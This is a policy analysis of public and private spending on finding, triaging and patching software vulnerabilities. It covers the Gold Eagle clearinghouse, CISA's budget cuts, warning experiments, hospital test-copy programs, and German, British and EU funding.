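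Free public tools help people who write software more than organizations that only run it. A volunteer can run an open-weight model, or one of the systems that DARPA's finalists published, on their own project and repair what it finds. A hospital runs programs that other companies wrote, usually without having the source code, so it couldn't fix most of the flaws the same tool found. A criminal gang could use a list of those flaws right away. Cheap tools could also lead attackers to target many small organizations that they have so far ignored.

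So free flaw-finding tools probably help attackers more than they help organizations that only use software, at least until vendors have searched their products and fixed the flaws they find. This is an inference from who can act on a finding, and nobody seems to have measured it. Free tools that test patches, list a company's machines or check its settings favor defenders more, because they are of little use to attackers. CISA's Cyber Hygiene program, which IAPS suggests copying, has a further advantage because the agency scans an organization's systems and sends the results only to that organization.

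Some good defenses don't need an advanced model. Provos recommends physical security keys for logins, blocking servers from contacting unknown outside addresses, and letting computers run only approved programs. From public breach reports, he estimates that these three measures would have hindered about 65 percent of the breaches. Large companies have used such measures for years, but the work required engineers whom few other organizations could hire. Provos thinks one engineer with an AI assistant can now do most of it. If he is right, small organizations could gain more from ordinary public models than from early access to restricted ones.

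### What a government could buy

A government could pay for access directly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want US officials to negotiate agreements with AI developers that cover federal agencies, their contractors and the operators of critical infrastructure. The agreements would include cheap models as well as the best ones, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Small models are probably good enough for routine checks of new code, so a funder could save Mythos for difficult programs and for testing whether a flaw is dangerous.

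Companies also already give away credits more freely than anything else. Anthropic promised Glasswing $100 million in free use, at least three times the $9 million to $30 million it might cost to repair every open-source flaw the company had reported by November. The comparison is loose because the credits also cover partners' own software. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. If spent on repairs, that money could cover even the higher estimate, though new reports would keep coming.

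Public money would do more where no company has a reason to pay. One example from Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt is software the government wrote for itself. Glasswing doesn't cover it, and only the government can fix it. They also propose developing AI systems that tell hospitals and utilities how to protect machines they can't patch. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also proposes grants, training and technical help for local governments, and test networks where researchers can try defensive tools safely.

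These proposals rest on the argument that access alone does not produce fixes. Somebody has to connect the model to an organization's systems, check its output, and make repairs without interrupting daily work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think many critical defenders lack the money and expertise for this. Anthropic's experience supports their view. Six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Its new program for critical infrastructure provides on-site engineers along with the models.

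The hypothetical hospital needed 70 days to test the vendor's update and find a night to restart its record system. Free access to the best flaw-finding model would not have shortened that time. An engineer who set up a copy of the record system and used an AI agent to test the update on it might have cut the time to a week or two, and the hospital could have reused the copy for the next update.

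## What governments have paid for and what it produced

Governments have paid for every stage of dealing with software flaws, from finding them to installing patches. They usually publish what they spend, but few check whether flaws were fixed sooner or what companies and volunteers would have done without the money.

### Gold Eagle

The newest American program came without a budget of its own. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, rank the repairs and help distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the heads of CISA and the NSA, so the NSA, which also collects flaws for spying, had a say in the design.

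The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. According to the White House (2026), it uses the "existing authorities and resources" of the federal government. The order also directed the White House budget office to look for grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws, but it did not require a similar search for money to repair those flaws.

Gold Eagle works mainly on triage. Reports arrive through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) then decide which ones to take up with vendors. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that existing disclosure programs continue alongside Gold Eagle. At the launch, a senior White House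 official also promised a team of government and industry engineers to help fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government has not said how many engineers the team will have.

Removing duplicates could save a lot of time. Suppose 60 reports arrive every working day and the analysts can check 50. After 100 days, 1,000 reports are waiting, and a new one waits 20 days. If a third of the reports are duplicates and software removes them first, only 40 a day are left and no queue forms. But maintainers could then receive up to 40 reports a day, and Gold Eagle does not pay them to fix anything.

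Katie Moussouris, who runs the consulting firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, doubts that even the first step will go smoothly. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck and that a disclosure program can't work if it can't process its reports. Her firm sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's record supports her, since maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 flaws it had reported by late May.

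Gold Eagle can also do little about duplicate searches, because it coordinates only the people who join. Researchers outside it will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Moussouris thinks a more realistic aim is to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

The clearinghouse's best prospect may be telling people which patches matter. The government knows more than most companies about what foreign spies and criminal gangs are after. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, which leads the rival Athena project, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a flaw and telling them how to respond is an important job for government. Moussouris replies that no central office can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same patching order and be right for all three. Both can be right, because the clearinghouse can say whether attackers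 are using a flaw, but only the hospital knows whether the affected machine is open to the internet.

Companies also have reasons to keep their findings to themselves. A store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target, and Moussouris points out that CISA left access keys for its own cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government has said little about what protection a company gets when it reports a flaw voluntarily.

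Such protection comes mostly from a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In August, a House defense bill included an extension, which the Senate had not yet approved.

Legal protection may not be enough to keep organizations sharing threat data. CISA's older Automated Indicator Sharing program lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attacks. Global Finance quotes a finding that it had 252 participants outside the federal government in 2020 but only 87 later, although the 2015 law was in force throughout.

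Some of Gold Eagle's work would have happened without it. Akrites, Athena and Lightwell had started before it opened, and Cybersecurity Dive noted at the launch that Akrites and Athena already involved leading AI companies. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in, although he would restaff CISA. But the private projects focus on open-source code, and their members are mostly large companies. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks shared information could help local governments and small operators most, since they can't look for flaws themselves.

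There is no public count of the reports Gold Eagle has received, the duplicates it has removed or the patches that followed. The White House said at the launch that intake had begun, and a month later Cybersecurity Dive still found the program's value unclear. Moussouris urged the government to record repair rates and times at the start, because otherwise nobody will know whether the program helped. The government may still be able to get a baseline from VINCE, which handled reports for years before July 2026 and should have records of how long vendors took to make repairs.

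### CISA's money and staff

Gold Eagle depends partly on CISA, which lost many of its staff in 2025. The White House has proposed a smaller CISA for fiscal year 2027. The totals and reductions in the table are from CISA's budget documents, as reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and cybersecurity professionals.

| | 2026 | Proposed for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about $2.88 billion | $2.49 billion | −13% |
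| Positions | 3,732 | 2,865 | −23% |
| Full-time equivalents | 3,294 | 2,528 | −23% |

Congress may not agree to this request. The size of the proposed cut depends on the baseline used, CyberScoop explains, because Congress had not passed the department's 2026 budget when the White House wrote the request. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan would reduce the number of security advisers around the country and cut training support for critical infrastructure operators. Small organizations rely on this help more than large ones do.

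The 867 positions may be mostly empty already. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left since Trump took office. That implies a little over 2,000 remained, well below the 2,865 positions in the request. The proposal would therefore make most of the earlier loss permanent instead of causing a second loss of the same size.

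CISA has begun to rebuild. It planned to hire about 300 people, but roughly 250 prospective hires were still awaiting clearance in September, according to the agency's chief (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Experienced people also keep leaving. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's work on tracking software flaws, was due to start a new job in November (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

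The agency has also changed how it uses its staff. In September it stopped publishing its weekly roundup of new flaws to concentrate on helping companies prioritize them (Geller, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, 2026). An October strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's services and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026).

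Nobody has measured what the cuts did to the country's security. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to investigate. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost. Auditors will struggle to separate the effect of fewer staff from that of the AI models that arrived soon afterward.

### What warnings achieve

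In September 2023, before the cuts, CISA reported that federal agencies fixed flaws in its KEV catalog nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The catalog costs little to run and targets patch installation, the step where many organizations lose the most time. But flaws that attackers are using also get more press coverage and more urgent vendor messages, so agencies would probably have fixed some of them faster even without the catalog.

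A CISA pilot program looked for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs use, and warned their owners. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings, and owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49 percent. That figure alone is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because some owners might have acted without them. Qualys' latest group of known exploited flaws shows a similar rate without personal warnings from CISA. By day 28, owners had closed 49 percent of the instances that were still open on day 7. The comparison is rough because those owners pay for a scanning service, which makes them more attentive than most, and CISA's count covers no fixed period.

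One experiment handled this problem better. Heartbleed was a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, and many servers were still vulnerable weeks after the patch. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) divided the affected network operators into two groups and emailed only one at first. Of the operators in that group, 39.5 percent patched, compared with 26.8 percent in the other.

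For every 100 operators warned, about 13 patched who would not yet have done so without the warning, or about a third of all those who patched after being warned. If CISA's warnings worked equally well, they account for roughly 270 of the 852 protected devices. That would still be a good result for 1,754 messages, though the scanning and the staff who know whom to contact cost more than the messages.

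The Heartbleed study is more than a decade old, and owners who now receive dozens of warnings may ignore them. A public agency could test whether they do by repeating the experiment. It could warn everyone within a few days and choose at random who hears first, so no one would go without help.

### Test copies for hospitals

ARPA-H's UPGRADE program aims to shorten delays like the 70 days that the invented hospital spent testing and installing an update. The agency announced the program in May 2024 with more than $50 million. It wants hospitals to be able to safely install a fix within days of detecting a flaw in their equipment.

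The program pays for several technologies meant to work together. One is a detailed digital copy of a hospital's equipment, on which staff can test a patch without risk to patients. Others automatically find flaws in the equipment and write defenses against them. A common platform helps the hospital decide what to install and when.

The US has about 6,000 hospitals, so the money comes to about $8,000 for each and pays only for the research. A hospital would still have to connect its own mix of devices to the platform, and small hospitals have the fewest people to do it. Costs will rise with the number of hospitals if each one needs a custom copy, but the cost of each additional hospital will fall if a model of one infusion pump works for every hospital that owns the pump.

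Companies would probably not have done this on their own. A maker of infusion pumps gains little from a test system that also covers its competitors' scanners and monitors, and no hospital can afford to build one for all the others. The flaw-finding is less unusual, since AI companies now pay for much of it.

There seem to be no public results from a working hospital yet. If ARPA-H uses the average patching delay as its measure, a hospital could halve its figure by replacing the few machines that have waited years for a patch, while patching everything else as slowly as before. Replacing those machines would be worthwhile, but the lower average would not show that the test copies work.

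The copies also create a risk, because a realistic model of a hospital's network, together with a list of its unpatched flaws, would be as useful to criminals as to the hospital. Whoever holds this material will have to guard it at least as carefully as patient records.

### Germany's maintenance money

Germany funds open-source maintainers through the Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund with money from the economy ministry. By early 2025 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects. One was log4j, which received nearly €600,000 after a 2021 flaw showed how many systems depended on it.

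This money can pay for triage, repairs, better tests and routine maintenance of old code. It helps attackers very little. Because it goes to projects that companies use without paying for, it is less likely than most subsidies to replace private money. A log4j maintainer who can work on the code full-time will probably fix flaws sooner. But the agency's public record mostly covers the work it commissioned, and there seems to be no comparison of repair times between projects it funded and similar ones it didn't.

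PHP shows why such a comparison would help. In 2024 the agency agreed to spend about €205,000 on the language, partly for a security audit of its core code. The PHP Foundation reported in April 2025 that the audit had produced 27 findings, of which 17 were relevant to security and three of those were severe. Eighteen months later, other serious flaws in PHP took many websites offline.

The audit evidently did not prevent that, but it may still have been worth the money, since attackers might otherwise have found some of the 17 problems. The budget also limited the auditors to the most important parts of the code. Still, the result suggests that a single search gives limited protection to a language that runs most of the web, especially when the next generation of AI tools will search the same code again. Paying more people to maintain PHP would have helped with whatever the next search found.

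The agency's newest project in this area should produce better evidence. On October 22, 2026, the OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* announced €115,000 to test whether maintainers can safely fix some flaws in public. The test will use Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. Keeping a flaw private slows its repair because only a few trusted people can work on it, and secrecy protects users less if several AI tools keep finding the same flaw.

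The researchers will first write rules for which kinds of flaws could be made public. AI software will apply the rules to real reports, without affecting how anyone handles them, so that the team can see where it makes mistakes. Then some eligible flaws will be fixed in open development and others through the usual private process. The team will mainly measure the time from the report to a released fix in every supported version. It will also record duplicate reports, maintainers' effort and any accidental early disclosure. If problems arise, a whole class of flaws can return to private handling.

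The Node.js result could answer a question that curl's maintainers had to settle by judgment. They moved all their low- and medium-severity reports into the open at once, which left no comparison group. The Node.js result will be convincing only if the eligible flaws that go public are chosen at random. Human maintainers will make the final decision on each report, and if they keep the hardest ones private, the open process will look faster than it is. One project may also have too few eligible flaws to detect an increase in attacks, which are rare for any given flaw.

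At €115,000, the project costs less than one experienced engineer for a year. If it shows that repairing minor flaws in the open is faster and safe, any other project can adopt the rules for free. Few of the larger programs have as clear a plan for measuring their effect.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has tried to get security fixes installed faster through certification. Since 2014, its Cyber Essentials scheme has certified organizations that meet basic security requirements, including installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. Applicants pay for the certificate, so the scheme costs taxpayers little. The government cites insurance data in which organizations with the scheme's controls made 92 percent fewer claims.

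The scheme probably doesn't account for most of that gap. Organizations that apply for a certificate tend to care about security already, and some would have patched within 14 days without it. The scheme probably has more effect on suppliers who need the certificate to win certain government contracts, because they didn't choose it freely. Comparing their claims before and after the requirement would be more informative.

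The British government also runs a Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which scans public bodies for security weaknesses, tells them how to fix each one and keeps checking until they do. In February 2026, the government said the service had cut the time to fix serious weaknesses in internet domain settings from almost two months to a little over a week, and had reduced the backlog of critical flaws by three-quarters.

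This is one of the few official figures that show a change in repair time, but it has no comparison group, so other improvements in public bodies' security may have contributed. Domain settings are also unusually easy to repair, since a technician can change one without restarting a server or testing connected programs. The result is therefore better evidence that persistent reminders work for simple repairs than that they work for hospital equipment.

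Britain has also spent about £70 million on prevention through its Digital Security by Design program, and companies promised more. Researchers used the money to build a prototype processor whose hardware stops most memory mistakes. Microsoft estimated that the underlying design, combined with other protections, would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory flaws reported to it in 2019. But ordinary computers don't yet contain such processors, so the program has had little chance to reduce attacks.

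In January 2022, the European Commission offered €200,000 in rewards for finding flaws in five open-source programs that public services use, including LibreOffice and Mastodon. Finders who also supplied a fix could earn 20 percent more. The bonus makes sense because a supplied fix saves maintainers work, though they still have to check it. Rewards can also attract worthless AI-written reports, which is why curl ended its reward program.

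Much of the larger EU spending pays for the response after a flaw has already caused damage. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, for example, has €36 million over three years to pay private firms that help with major incidents. Their work can shorten a hospital's shutdown, but it doesn't get a patch installed. Euronews reported in 2026 that nobody had checked the results of the EU's cybersecurity spending, which amounts to billions of euros across many such programs.

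### Proposals without a budget

Several well-known proposals still have no public funding, and some don't request any. The National Academies consultation calls for a higher level of basic security across society, with better software and faster responses. But its terms ruled out formal recommendations, so it proposes no program or sum for Congress to vote on. A private philanthropic fund paid for the consultation.

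In the week of the PHP shutdowns, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published Quintin's appeal for companies to support open-source projects. The appeal is voluntary and sets no amount. A nearly identical appeal followed the log4j flaw in 2021.

Moussouris goes further and would have governments pay maintainers, consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws, and require companies that sell closed-source software to spend a percentage of their profit on the open-source libraries they use. She doesn't name the percentage, but at 0.1 percent, a vendor with $1 billion in yearly profit would owe $1 million, enough for six or seven engineers at $150,000 each. The hard part would be deciding which libraries get the money, since a vendor's product may contain hundreds.

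IAPS recommends expanding programs like DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and copying a CISA pilot that used AI to detect flaws. It also recommends more free public tools, such as Ghidra, which the NSA released in 2019. Ghidra helps people understand a finished program without its source code. Defenders use it to study malware, and attackers can use it to study the products they want to break into. A tool that tests patches on a copy of a hospital's records system would give attackers much less help.

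State governments are adding programs too. In August 2026, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. It has no published results, and it will also need a record of repair times from before it started.

### What each kind of spending does

The slowest step varies by owner. For a volunteer project it is usually checking reports and writing fixes, while for a hospital it is testing and installing them. The table's assessment of each kind of spending therefore depends on where the money is most likely to go.

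| Spending | Does it help attackers too? | Does it act on the slowest step? | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, such as the AI Cyber Challenge, audits and rewards | Often, if the tools are public or patches reach users late | Rarely, because reports already arrive faster than repairs | Yes for flaws found, but not for attacks prevented |
| Triage and patch writing, such as Gold Eagle and Germany's grants | Little, though thieves would want any central store of unpatched flaws | Yes for volunteer projects, no for hospitals | Not yet for public programs, but the Node.js pilot has a plan to do so |
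| Deployment, such as CISA's warnings, Britain's scanning service and UPGRADE | Little, as long as test copies and scan results stay private | Yes for most organizations that only use software | Partly: an experiment for warnings, a before-and-after figure for British scanning, nothing yet for UPGRADE |
| Prevention, such as safer processors and DARPA's TRACTOR | Hardly at all | It avoids later repairs, but takes years to reach old equipment | Yes for Google's switch to safer languages, not yet for public programs |
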